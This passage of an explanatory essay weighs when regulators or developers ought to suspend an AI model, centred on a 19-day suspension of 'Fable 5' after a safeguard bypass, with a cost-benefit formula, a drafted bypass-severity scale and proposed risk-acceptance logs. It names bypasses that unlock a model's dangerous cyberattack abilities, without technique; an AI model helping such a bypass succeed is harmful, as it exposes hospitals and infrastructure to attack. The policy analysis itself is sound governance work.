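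Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases, internal use and training where they find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set limit on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how anyone would enforce the limits. thezvi relays Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill seems to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a deployment, which would run counter to Amodei's proposal.

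### Weighing interruption against exposure

A suspension is worth its cost if it avoids more harm each day than users lose each day. A rough sum for the harm avoided is:

daily harm avoided = (added yearly probability ÷ 365) × size of the harm × share of attackers with no substitute

Suppose a suspension costs users $5 million a day and a new bypass makes a $10 billion cyberattack more likely. If no attacker could get the same help elsewhere, the bypass would have to raise the yearly probability of an attack by about 18 percentage points for the suspension to be worth its cost. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the threshold would be only about 0.18 points, or about 1.8 points if nine attackers in ten could get the same help elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but reasonable people disagree about Fable 5 because they make different assumptions about how much damage an attack would do and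 how many attackers have no substitute. Anthropic in effect argued that the share with no substitute was close to zero, which would make even a short suspension a waste.

But the Commerce Department could not have known that on June 12. Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. If a regulator suspects that a bypass might open up a model's most dangerous abilities, it can justify suspending the model for a few days to find out, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The justification weakens once tests show that the bypass is narrow, so a good order would expire unless the regulator renewed it.

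Gill's reason for avoiding grounding only partly applies to AI. Soldiers who want to keep flying a faulty helicopter mostly risk their own safety, whereas most of the customers who lost access to Fable 5 were not the people a cyberattack would have hurt. Their complaints are good evidence of the harm a suspension causes, but customers can't consent on behalf of a hospital whose computers an attacker might shut down. When the hazard is hacking, a national cyber defense agency would fill the role of the military's user representative better than customers would.

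Withdrawing a model can remove protection as well as danger, because defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. A business that has built its work around one model may also fall back on something less reliable. Partial measures avoid some of these problems. For example, Anthropic's new classifier blocks certain requests and leaves the model available for others.

Competition also pushes developers to keep a model available during reassessment. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called that substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Those pauses affected future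 products, whereas withdrawing a current one would also send paying customers to rivals the same day, so developers are likely to be slower to do it.

For a hosted model, the best default is probably to tighten safeguards or restrict users as soon as credible evidence arrives, and to let a named official restore full access or accept the risk until a fixed date. Withdrawal makes sense when partial measures don't work or the possible harm is enormous, but it is hard to agree on what counts as enormous before an emergency. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for bypasses, which would score how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first two scores resemble severity and the last two resemble probability. But the proposal sets no score at which a developer must withdraw a model. For the most severe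 class, the only commitment is to begin preliminary mitigations immediately. The example given for that class is a bypass that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks.

Evidence from the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 could settle much of the dispute about the effects of suspending a model. Anthropic has records of the requests its classifiers blocked on its other models before, during and after the suspension. Rival companies could count suspicious requests from new accounts over the same period. If misuse moved almost entirely to other models, suspending one model accomplishes little unless rival models are weaker or are suspended too. If much of the misuse stopped, even a short suspension is more valuable than Anthropic acknowledged. A survey of customers could show how many switched to another model without trouble and how many had to stop work.

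Developers would also have to record each time they left a model available despite a higher risk. Each entry would give the revised estimate, the person who accepted it, the deadline staff promised for a fix, and the date the fix arrived. After a few dozen entries, outsiders could see whether developers usually fix the problem or keep accepting the higher risk.
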